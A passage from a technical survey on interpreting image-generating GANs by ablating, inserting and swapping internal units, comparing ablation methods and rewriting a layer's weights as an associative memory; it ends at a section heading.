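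The combined figure can hide an imbalance between ablation and insertion. If ablation left the trees at 20% and insertion raised them to 47%, the effect would again be 1.35, although the generator can evidently produce trees without these units. A set of units counts as causal only if ablation removes the object and insertion adds it, so both results are worth checking.

### Searching for a small causal set

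Objects usually depend on more than one unit, and a layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different subsets of 20. Bau and colleagues could not try them all, so they gave every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far to override it. At the chosen positions, the partly ablated and partly inserted activations are

$$(1-\alpha_u)\, r_u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u$$

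For a unit with an activation of 6, a constant of 10 and a weight of 0.25, these are 4.5 and 7. Because the weights can change by small amounts, gradient descent can search for good ones:

1. Start each unit's weight at its IoU with the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit.
2. Generate images and pick positions to test. Half of them contain the object. The other half do not, but would if all 512 units took their constants. Most positions picked at random would be useless for a class such as doors, because they would fall on sky or grass.
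3. Compute the average causal effect $\delta_\alpha$ and adjust the weights to reduce $-\delta_\alpha + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert$. Clip each weight to the range from 0 to 1, and repeat from step 2.
4. Keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

Bau and colleagues compared this search with simply taking the units with the highest IoU. They switched off increasing numbers of tree units in a generator of church exteriors, and the sets found by the search removed more trees than sets of the same size chosen by IoU.

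IoU is a weaker guide because it depends only on where a unit is active, not on how later layers use its output. Suppose one unit closely follows the outlines of trees but has small weights in the next layer, while another is active on both trees and hedges and has large weights. The first unit has the higher IoU, but ablating the second removes more trees. The search also measures the combined effect of units, which IoU cannot.

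Bau and colleagues added the penalty on $\lVert \alpha \rVert$ to keep the set of units small, but the penalty is smaller when similar units share the weight. If two units have the same effect, $\lVert \alpha \rVert$ is about 0.71 when each has a weight of 0.5, and 1 when one of them has all the weight. The search may therefore spread the weight over many interchangeable units, and the cut to 20 then discards some that matter.

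### Removing trees from churches

The most precise measurement of tree removal comes from the 2020 paper, which went back to ranking units by IoU. When Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in layer 4 of the church generator that best matched trees, the number of tree pixels across 10,000 random images fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and Bau and colleagues judged the images to be about as realistic as before.

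Walls and windows appeared where trees had disappeared. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed more of the building than it showed. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) also interprets the result as evidence that a generator may produce objects and then hide them behind others.

Another possibility is that the later layers made up the wall after the ablation by continuing it from the visible parts of the building. The generator's architecture limits how much this can explain, because the 3×3 convolutions after layer 4 together let an activation affect the image only up to 62 pixels beyond its own grid cell, or just under two cells. A window deeper than that inside a large tree can't be a continuation of the visible wall. It must come from the activations that the ablation left in place under the tree, or from something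 the later layers draw by default. Those activations need not describe a finished window, only provide enough for the later layers to draw one.

### Chairs that would not go away

For other objects, Bau and colleagues (2018) used sets of 20 units from the search. They ablated five such sets in a generator of conference rooms, one for each class of object, and measured the share of pixels that disappeared over 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later wrote in *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the work, that not every object has a "simple causal encoding".

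The result also depended on the type of room. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference-room chairs. In some scenes, the windows shrank or turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. Chairs are almost essential to a conference room, for example, and modern building codes require windows in bedrooms. The team did not test this idea, which they could have done by checking whether the objects found in nearly every training photograph are generally the hardest to remove. Alternatively, the generator may use more than 20 units for chairs and tables because they fill much of a conference room.

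### Artefact units

Some units are most active in images with obvious faults. To find them, Bau and colleagues took 1,000 images from a generator and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose images had noticeable artefacts. They generated 10,000 images that strongly activated these units and compared them with 50,000 photographs, before and after switching the units off. They also showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more realistic.

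| Intervention | FID | How often people preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 hand-picked units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are an important control because they rule out the possibility that switching off any 20 units improves the pictures. Bau and colleagues give different figures in the 2019 account, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11, but the proportional improvement is similar. The figures describe images selected for activating the faulty units, so they do not support the original paper's claim that this simple change beats the best GANs of the time. They show that ablation repairs bad images, but provide little information about the generator's ordinary output.

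Bau and colleagues also tried to find the units automatically, using the per-unit FID described earlier. Of the 20 units with the worst FID, 10 were among the 20 picked by hand. A random selection of 20 units would include fewer than one of these on average.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* that this automatic method could pick the wrong units. In their church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID was most active in images that looked natural. They replaced FID with a classifier trained on some photographs and on 2,000 generated images that they had labelled as normal or faulty. They then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that most influenced the classifier's decision, and scored each unit by its IoU with the highlighted faults.

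They first used these scores to ablate the worst 20 units in layer 6. They also tried a gentler method that goes through the first six layers in order and scales down the worst 20% of units in each, instead of setting them to zero. The table gives the FID for 1,000 faulty images from each of three progressive GANs, with 1,000 normal images for comparison.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
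|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Faulty, random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Faulty, units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Faulty, units matching the faults ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Faulty, units scaled down over six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Ablating the units with the worst FID improved the churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse. The gentler version did best on all three and brought the churches close to normal. People inspected 500 of its repaired images from each generator and judged 47–55% free of faults and 86–96% improved. Some repairs removed too much. A few faces lost their glasses even though the fault was in the background, and Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned an unwanted association.

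The gain was much smaller in StyleGAN2, where FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08 on 100 faulty faces. StyleGAN2 changes its convolution weights with every latent code, so Tousi and colleagues could not find one list of faulty units for all images and had to score the units separately for each image.

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, used no labels. They noticed that activations in faulty regions are often high only for a narrow range of latent codes. They measured how sharply each activation peaks around the current code, then scaled down the 100 units with the sharpest peaks in each layer up to layer 4. They judged the results with a realism score that compares an image with similar photographs. The score rose for five of the seven generators they tested, including all four StyleGAN2 models. It fell for the progressive GAN's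 bedrooms, from 1.017 to 1.002, and for its churches, from 1.012 to 1.000. The faults in those images were severe, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that simple ablation may not be enough to correct them.

### Doors on buildings and in the sky

In the best-known insertion experiment, Bau and colleagues chose 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator and set them to the same fixed values at a single grid position. They did this for five buildings, and each gained a different door, with a size, angle, material and style that suited the building. So these units seem to make a door appear at a given place, while the surroundings determine what it looks like.

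The 2020 paper repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by IoU and set each to a level that it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. They did this at each of the 64 positions in 10,000 images and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and almost never in trees or in the sky. The count can also rise when an existing door gets larger, as happened in one of the 2018 images.

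Since the inserted values were always the same, the different results on a wall and in the sky must come from the other activations and from how the later layers combine them with the door units. Given the distance worked out above, the layer-4 activations that matter lie within about two cells of where the door would be. They can still reflect the layout of the whole scene, because every layer-4 activation depends on the latent code.

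Bau and colleagues traced the inserted signal through the later layers by comparing activations with and without the insertion. They divided each unit's change by that unit's usual magnitude and averaged the results within each layer. They plotted insertions that produced a visible change separately from those that did not. The small change at layer 4 grew until it peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the effect was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky.

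This is good evidence that the generator follows a rule about context, because identical signals have different effects in different surroundings. It doesn't explain how the rule works, since an average over a layer does not identify the units or weights responsible. Bau and colleagues write that later layers can "veto" a door, which suggests that something in the sky suppresses it. But the door units might instead need support from active wall units, which the sky lacks. They leave this question open. If inserting the door units and ablating the sky units at the same position produced a door, suppression would be the better explanation. Door units may also never be this active in the sky during normal use, in which case training never determined how later layers should respond to them.

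In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) traced signals through a GAN that generates speech as raw sound. They averaged the feature maps in each layer and observed how spikes of activity in the intermediate layers changed as they gradually changed one number in the latent code. This connects the latent code to each layer, but because they changed the code and not the units, it does not test whether any particular unit is necessary for a sound.

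### Painting with units

GAN Paint is a drawing tool built on the same interventions. Bau and colleagues describe it as one of the first image editors based on GANs, and the first to show that users could paint objects by directly changing a network's activations. Each object on its palette corresponds to 20 units. Drawing switches these units on under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. When a user painted a dome over a church's steeple, the generator replaced the steeple and joined the dome to the rest of the building.

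Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, write drawing and erasing as a single formula:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\, r + m\, s\, p_c$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the object's units at the positions under the brush and 0 everywhere else, and $p_c$ is the units' average activation for the object. The user sets the strength $s$, and $s = 0$ erases the object. If $p_c$ comes from one reference image instead of an average, the new object takes on some of that image's appearance. This worked better for some objects than others. For domes, the reference image could change the shape but not the colour.

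The tool also works on real photographs. It first recovers the photograph's layer-4 features by inversion, then applies the edit. These features cannot reproduce every detail, so the tool adjusts the activations in the later layers until everything outside the brush strokes matches the original. This adjustment took up to 30 seconds per edit. People preferred the adjusted edit to the same edit without the adjustment in about 63% of comparisons.

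Erasing was less reliable. When one user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained.

### Why objects only partly disappear

When half the trees remain after an ablation, other units may be producing the same trees in place of the ablated ones (redundancy). The trees may instead depend on many units that each contribute a little (distributed coding), or the experimenter may have ablated the wrong units.

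This example shows how to tell redundancy from distributed coding. Suppose only two units, A and B, affect a window. The table gives the percentage of the window that remains in three possible cases.

| Units left on | Either unit is enough | Each unit adds half | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| B only | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

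Ablating both units gives the same result in all three cases, and ablating only A does not show whether B could have replaced it. To distinguish the cases, an experimenter has to ablate the units both separately and together, so measuring the effect of one fixed set of 20 units is not enough.

There is some evidence for each explanation. The kitchen generator that drew windows without its window unit points to redundancy. Xu and Zheng could locate objects accurately from a weighted sum of all the units, which fits distributed coding, but the later layers may not use the information in that way.

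Some of the trees probably remained because the units were badly chosen. The 53.3% figure comes from ranking units by IoU, which had done worse than the search in 2018. Bau and colleagues got much closer to complete removal in a classifier when they chose units by their measured effect. Ablating 20 of its 512 units reduced its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is loose, because classifier accuracy and the area covered by trees are very different measures.

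Tousi and colleagues found a texture fault in some of their church images that neither of their automatically chosen sets of 20 units removed. Several units contributed to the fault, and both sets had missed some of them. When the researchers picked 15 texture units by hand, the fault went away.

Ablating more units does not always work. In another church image, Tousi and colleagues ablated larger and larger sets of units to remove a stain in the top right corner. The stain shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated as well. At least some of the added units must have contributed to normal parts of the scene, so no cut-off along that ranking would have removed the stain without damaging the rest of the image.

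A bad choice of units is less likely to explain why tables and chairs remained, because Bau and colleagues used the search to choose those units. The limit of 20 units may still have been too low. If so, removing 40 or 80 should eventually clear the chairs from the room, and researchers would then need to check what else disappeared with them.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, ablated many combinations of units instead of one fixed set, using a small face-generating GAN with 1,987 units in six layers. Their method starts with every unit off, switches them on one at a time in a random order, and records how each pixel changes at each step. A unit's average effect on a pixel over many orders is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They calculated these values for every pixel of 32 faces.

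They then grouped units with similar contributions and ablated whole groups. Removing the group for brown hair turned a brown-haired person blond, and removing the group for blond hair did the reverse. Removing the group for teeth closed an open smile. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth also closed the smile, but a dark patch appeared around the eyes.

A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over many combinations of other units, so it can reveal a contribution that ablating the unit alone would miss. But it gives unit A the same value, 50, in all three cases in the table above. If either unit is enough, A adds 100 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of 50. If each unit adds half, A always adds 50. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it joins first and 100 when it joins second, which also averages 50. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual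 contributions do not reveal redundancy, and plan to measure interactions between pairs of units. They also note that their method identifies what a unit contributes but not how.

They suggest that the generator could replace brown hair or an open smile because a natural alternative exists, whereas a face has no simple substitute for eyes. The dark patch could also be a side effect of the method. Setting so many units to zero at once may produce activations that no latent code would give, and the later layers would then be generating the image from an input they never received in training.

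## 2018 to 2020: swapping groups of channels between images

Forcing units to zero or to a high constant may show only how the later layers respond to an unfamiliar input, not what the units normally do. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) instead took the replacement values from a second generated image, so that each group of channels received activations it takes in normal use.

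### Which activations can occur together

Besserve and colleagues describe the generator as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities computed from it. The latent code determines the values of the channels in a chosen layer, and these determine the image. A counterfactual is the image that the same latent code would have produced if some channels had taken other values. Ablation and insertion both create counterfactuals.

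They call an intervention on a generated image faithful if the unmodified generator could always have produced the result from some latent code. Suppose that a layer has only two channels, A and B, with one activation each, and that the two activations are always equal and lie between 1 and 5. Copying only A from an image with activations (4, 4) into one with (2, 2) gives (4, 2), which no latent code produces, although 4 is a normal value for A and 2 for B. Copying both channels gives (4, 4), which the generator can produce. Setting both to zero gives (0, 0), which never occurs because the activations are always at least 1.

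Copying both channels can also produce a combination that never occurs. If a third channel C always equals 6 − A, the two images have activations (2, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 2), and copying A and B from the second image into the first gives (4, 4, 4). The swap avoids such combinations only if C varies independently of A and B.

This leads to the definition of a modular group. Write $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of activations that the whole layer can take, $\mathcal{V}_E$ for those that a group of channels $E$ can take, and $\mathcal{V}_{\bar E}$ for those of the remaining channels. The group is modular if

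$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_E \times \mathcal{V}_{\bar E}$$

so that every state of the group can occur with every state of the rest. Besserve and colleagues prove that any change to a modular group is faithful as long as the group stays within $\mathcal{V}_E$.

A group of channels is certain to be modular if it depends on different numbers in the latent code from the other channels. A progressive GAN does not meet this condition, because its first layer mixes all 512 numbers into every feature map. Exact modularity is very unlikely in such a network. Layer 4 has 32,768 activations computed from 512 numbers, so 500 of its 512 channels probably contain enough information to determine the whole latent code. If so, they also determine the other 12 channels, which therefore cannot vary independently. In practice, researchers can test only whether a group is close enough to modular for swaps to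 give sensible images.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for swaps of single activations. Such swaps must eventually produce an unnatural combination unless the natural combinations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural combinations fill a circle of radius 1, swapping between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

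An unnatural combination can still be harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel the difference. Grant and colleagues also constructed a small classifier in which it is not harmless. They shifted the activations for one class by the average difference between the two classes, and the classifier's decision changed as expected. But in one case the new decision depended entirely on a unit that no natural input had activated. The experiment would have appeared to confirm a hypothesis about the classifier while using a pathway it never normally uses.

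### Making a hybrid image

To test a group of channels $E$ in one layer, Besserve and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw two latent codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, generate an image from each, and store the layer's activations.
2. Take the activations of the channels in $E$ from the second image and those of all the other channels from the first.
3. Run the later layers on this combination to get a hybrid image.
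4. At each pixel, record the absolute difference between the hybrid and the first image.
5. Repeat with many pairs of codes and average the differences, also averaging over the three colours.

The result is an influence map, which shows where in the image the group has an effect. Writing $v_E(z)$ for the group's activations, $v_{\bar E}(z)$ for the others and $f$ for the later layers, it is

$$\mathrm{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left|\, f\big(v_E(z_2),\, v_{\bar E}(z_1)\big) - G(z_1) \right|$$

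The absolute value prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If a swap brightens a pixel by 30 in half of the pairs and darkens it by 30 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the influence map's value at that pixel is 30. The influence map measures any visible change, unlike the average causal effect, which measures how much of one class of object appears.

A layer has too many possible groups of channels to try them all, so Besserve and colleagues started with single channels. They computed an influence map for each one, smoothed it and marked the quarter of pixels with the highest values. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each map as a weighted sum of a few template patterns, and assigned each channel to the group whose template contributed most to its map. The researchers chose the number of templates themselves.

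The method therefore groups channels by where they affect the image. Besserve and colleagues prove that it finds the correct groups in a simple model network. The proof assumes that each group depends on its own latent number and that each group has some area of the image that only it affects. Photographs of one object against a background roughly fit the second assumption, because the object rarely reaches the borders and the background rarely fills the centre.

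### Hair, koalas and teddy bears

Besserve and colleagues first tried this on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained with an encoder to reconstruct images. When they divided the channels of a VAE trained on faces into three groups, one group affected the background, one the face and one the hair. To check that the groups were stable, they separately clustered two overlapping selections of channels. More than 90% of the shared channels fell into matching groups, and considerably fewer did with four groups. In a simple GAN trained on the same faces, three groups were again the most stable, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, so stable groups need not match the parts a person would name.

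They then used BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper faces. Swapping channels in one layer had little visible effect, so they swapped the same group in two successive layers, 5 and 6. One of the three groups transferred the hair from the second image to the first. Another transferred the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and the third transferred the eyelids and the shape of the face.

To measure how realistic the hybrids were, they computed the FID between sets of 10,000 images. The table gives each distance as a multiple of the FID between photographs and ordinary generated images.

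| Images | Distance from photographs | Distance from generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated images | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first group swapped | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, second group swapped | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Hybrids, third group swapped | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The swaps increased the FID, which measures distance from photographs, by only 2% to 16%. This supports the claim that they were nearly faithful, but a swap that changed nothing would not have increased the FID at all. The first group's low figures may mean only that swapping it changed the images least. A few badly damaged hybrids would also hardly affect the FID.

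The last experiments mixed images of different classes using BigGAN, which generates an image from a latent code and a class label. In hybrids of a cockerel and an ostrich, the bird stayed similar and the background changed. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear were stranger. One showed a teddy bear in a tree, and another showed an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour in front of wood.

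Such pictures are probably not faithful, because BigGAN may have no latent code that puts a teddy bear in a tree. Besserve and colleagues note that an unfaithful intervention can either cause artefacts or "allow extrapolation", meaning that it produces a plausible scene unlike anything in the training data. The definition of faithfulness does not separate these outcomes, so a person still has to look at the hybrids to tell which occurred.

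They also tested four image classifiers on the koala hybrids. They describe three of the hybrids as roughly teddy bears in a koala's surroundings. NASNet classified two of these as "teddy", two other classifiers did so for one each, and a ResNet for none. They conclude that the background misleads NASNet less easily than the others, but three images are too few to establish this. If a hybrid also has a koala's colouring, classifying it as "koala" is not clearly a mistake.

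### Training a generator to tolerate swaps

A follow-up paper, *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020), explains why training may not produce parts that can change independently. For example, a toy generator could draw a pair of eyes by first setting their positions and then drawing an eye at each one. Stretching the first step moves the eyes apart without changing their shape. But many other pairs of steps divide the work differently and still produce exactly the same training images, and the same stretch can then have a different result. The discriminator receives only finished images, so it cannot favour the division that separates position from shape. In toy examples, ordinary gradient descent could even work against that division.

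The StyleGAN paper provides evidence that training can help generators combine latent codes. During training, Karras and colleagues generated some images from two codes, switching from one to the other partway through the layers. They then tested how well generators worked with such mixtures.

| Share of training images with mixing allowed | FID, one code | FID, two codes | FID, four codes |
|---|---|---|---|
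| 0% | 4.42 | 8.22 | 17.41 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 5.11 | 9.03 |

Mixing two codes nearly doubled the FID of the generator trained without mixing, but raised the FID of the generator trained with mixing by only about 16%. A generator can therefore learn to handle combinations it would otherwise handle badly, with no loss of quality on ordinary images. These mixtures combine whole layers, so they are not evidence that channels within a layer form modular groups.

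### Groups without labels

Influence maps need no segmentation network, unlike Bau and colleagues' search for causal units, and can reveal a group of channels that affects a feature with no label. For example, the unit for white letterbox bars would probably have a distinctive map, with high values along the top and bottom of the image. The researcher must still look at the hybrids to work out what each group does.

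The main weakness of influence maps is that they average over many images, so they work best when each part of the picture stays in roughly the same place. In centred photographs of faces, hair is nearly always at the top. In photographs of churches, trees can stand in front of the building or on either side. The average map of a tree channel might therefore cover much of the lower half of the image and resemble the map of a car channel. Segmentation avoids this problem because it locates the trees separately in each image.

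The two methods also select units differently. Bau and colleagues' search keeps the units with the largest combined effect on one class, while clustering assigns every channel to a group, even if it affects several parts of the image. Besserve and colleagues found that some influence maps spread over areas belonging to different groups. Their method is therefore better suited to dividing a layer into broad regions of influence than to finding the 20 units that matter most for doors.

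### Zero, the average or another image's value

Transplanting activations is a form of resample ablation, one of several ways to choose what replaces a unit's normal activation.

| Method | Replacement value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The unit may rarely be near zero |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over many inputs | The average may never occur |
| Resample ablation | The unit's value on another random input | The value may conflict with other units |
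| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage | It depends on how one measures damage |

If a unit's activation is 0 in half of all images and 10 in the other half, its average is 5, a value it never takes. Zero is normal for this unit, but not for one that varies between 8 and 12. A value resampled from another image is always normal for the unit. Resampling a whole group of channels from a single other image also preserves the relations within the group, but not its relations with other channels.

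Later comparisons of ablation methods come mainly from language models and image classifiers, so they apply to generators only by analogy. They suggest that the choice of method often has little effect on which parts of a network appear important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of components in five language models and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for large components and 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons, and the paper's conclusions held under both methods.

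The two methods can agree much less when a unit's average activation is far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the correlation between them was at least 0.988 for five language models with averages close to zero, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages were often clearly different from zero. This could matter for a progressive GAN, because its nonlinearity shrinks negative activations, which tends to push averages above zero.

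Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simple way to see the problem. They compare a unit's activation $a$ on one prompt with its activation $a'$ on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite answer. Suppose the two activations are 6 and 2, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the unit to zero is then a dose of −2, which goes beyond the value for the opposite answer. Similarly, if a unit in a generator averages 6 on trees and 2 elsewhere, zeroing it would give the later layers a lower value than they usually receive where there are no trees.

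The choice of replacement value also has a large effect on how important a component seems. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that an ablation deletes the information a component carried, but the replacement value can also give later layers misleading information, which they call spoofing. A constant contains no information about the input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They searched for the least damaging constant for each component of GPT-2-small on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, this constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, so most of the apparent effect of zero ablation was spoofing.

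Resample ablation did worse than mean ablation here even though each value it inserts is natural. This may be partly because it changes activations more. If a unit's activation has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ when the mean replaces it and $2\sigma^2$ when an independent sample does, because both values vary. The typical change is therefore $\sqrt{2}$ times as large with resampling. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses this to explain why resampling did more damage to an image classifier, although both methods ranked its 12 blocks almost identically.

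They also tested how much of the damage from mean ablation depends on what a block had computed. For comparison, they added a change of the same size at the same place, with its values shuffled across channels. Ablating a single block of the smallest MambaVision classifier lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes did almost the same damage. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes. A drop in accuracy may therefore show only that the network is sensitive to changes at that point.

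When Kousar and Zia ablated all six of MambaVision's attention blocks together, however, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffling the blocks' changes while keeping them aligned with one another lowered it by 7.8 points. The blocks' content therefore mattered, although ablating them one at a time had not shown this.

The same control would strengthen experiments on generators. Bau and colleagues compared switching off their 20 artefact units with switching off 20 random units. But the random units may be much less active in the faulty images, in which case switching them off would change the layer less. Shuffling the original change across channels would produce a change of the same size.

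### Network Bending

In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) also manipulated groups of channels without labels, but for artistic purposes. They wanted images and sounds unlike the training data, so they had no reason to keep their interventions faithful.

Broad and colleagues grouped channels by the shapes of their feature maps. For each layer, they trained a small network to compress each feature map into 10 numbers and identify from them which channel the map came from. Channels with similar maps received similar numbers. The researchers averaged each channel's numbers over 1,000 images, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the channels in each StyleGAN2 layer into three to five groups. Like IoU, this method measures only where channels are active, not what they contribute to the image.

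A user can then set a group to zero, multiply it by a number, or treat its feature maps as small pictures and rotate, shrink or thicken them. In a face generator, zeroing one group replaced the eyes with skin, while thickening the active regions of another enlarged the nose. For the video *Disembodied gaze*, the artists zeroed every group in one layer except the one for eyes, which left intact eyes surrounded by skin and hair.

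The same approach worked on sound. Broad and colleagues trained a VAE on spectrograms of 3,461 music tracks. A spectrogram is an image of how strong each frequency is over time. One group of channels in the VAE's first layer controlled transients, the sharp onsets of notes and drum beats. Zeroing the group removed transients from a reconstructed track, and doubling its activations made them stronger.

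In one example, Broad and colleagues zeroed a group in layer 3 of a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, which removed only a small piece of roof behind the trees. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees and revealed a church with altered gables. They conclude that ablation alone cannot show what a group does, because the network contains so much redundancy. This is a fair warning, although Bau and colleagues had inserted units as well as ablating them.

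The example is weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears. Zeroing an activation $a$ changes it by $-a$, whereas multiplying it by 5 changes it by $+4a$, four times as much and in the opposite direction. The trees may have disappeared because the later layers received activations far outside their normal range. Multiplying by 2 would have changed the activation by the same amount as zeroing it, and trying several values between 1 and 5 would have shown whether the trees faded gradually or disappeared only at the larger values.

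## 2020: rewriting a rule in the weights of one layer

Editing activations changes one image at a time, so someone who wants to replace church domes with spires has to mark the dome in each image. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the generator's weights instead, so that every image it makes afterwards follows the new rule.

To rewrite a rule, Bau and colleagues changed the weights of only one layer, and only in a direction they calculated beforehand. They restricted the change because StyleGAN2 has about 30 million weights. If all of them are trained further to reproduce a few hand-edited images, the generator can easily memorise those images without applying the change anywhere else.

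### A layer as a memory

To find this direction, they treated the layer as an associative memory, an old idea in which a matrix $W$ stores pairs of vectors, each a key and a value. Multiplying $W$ by a key $k$ retrieves its value, $v = Wk$.

In a convolutional layer, a key is the list of activations at one position in the input, and its value is the patch of numbers those activations add to the output. If the layer has 512 incoming units, 256 outgoing units and 3×3 filters, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 3×3×256 = 2,304. The overlapping patches from all positions add up to the layer's output, so this is the same convolution with the calculation grouped by input position.

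This view is useful because one key matches similar parts of many images, and the later layers draw a particular arrangement of shapes from its value. If a key occurs wherever the generator is about to draw a dome, giving that key the value of a spire should turn domes into spires everywhere.

### Changing one value and sparing the others

If all the keys were at right angles to one another, changing one value would not affect the rest. Real keys overlap. Collect the existing keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, and let $k_*$ be the key to change and $v_*$ its new value. The new weights should solve

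$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_*$$

so that the new value is exact and the old ones change as little as possible. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the solution satisfies

$$W_1 KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

The original weights $W_0$ solve the same problem without the constraint, so $W_0 KK^T = VK^T$. This is certain to hold if $V$ contains the values that the trained layer already produces. Substituting it and writing $C = KK^T$ gives

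$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The update is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector, $d = C^{-1}k_*$. This vector depends only on the key to change and the statistics of all the keys. The new value affects only $\Lambda$.

Suppose a memory has two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its values are single numbers. The weights $W_0 = (3, 2)$ give the first key the value 3 and the second the value 5. To change the first value to 7, compute

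$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to the other key, (1, 1). Here $\Lambda = 4$, so the new weights are (3, 2) + 4 × (1, −1) = (7, −2). The first key now has the value 7, and the second still has the value 5. Adding 4 along the first key, (1, 0), would have given the weights (7, 2) and also changed the second key's value from 5 to 9.

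With more keys than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Adding a third key, (0, 1), whose value under $W_0$ is 2, changes the direction to (2/3, −1/3) and $\Lambda$ to 6, so the new weights are (7, 0). The first value is 7 as requested, but the second rises from 5 to 7 and the third falls from 2 to 0. These weights give the smallest total squared error of any that meet the request. A layer with 512 incoming units processes far more than 512 different keys, so editing it will nearly always have side effects.

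The formula for $\Lambda$ assumes a purely linear layer. A real one also has a nonlinearity and, in StyleGAN2, scales that depend on the latent code. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ but search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. Writing $g(k; W)$ for the whole layer, they minimise

$$\lVert v_* - g(k_*; W_0 + \Lambda d^T) \rVert$$

A dome usually covers several grid positions with different keys, so the method can also allow changes in several directions at once, which gives an update of higher rank. The preferred version takes ordinary gradient steps on all the layer's weights and, after every ten steps, removes any change outside the allowed directions.

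### Hats for horses

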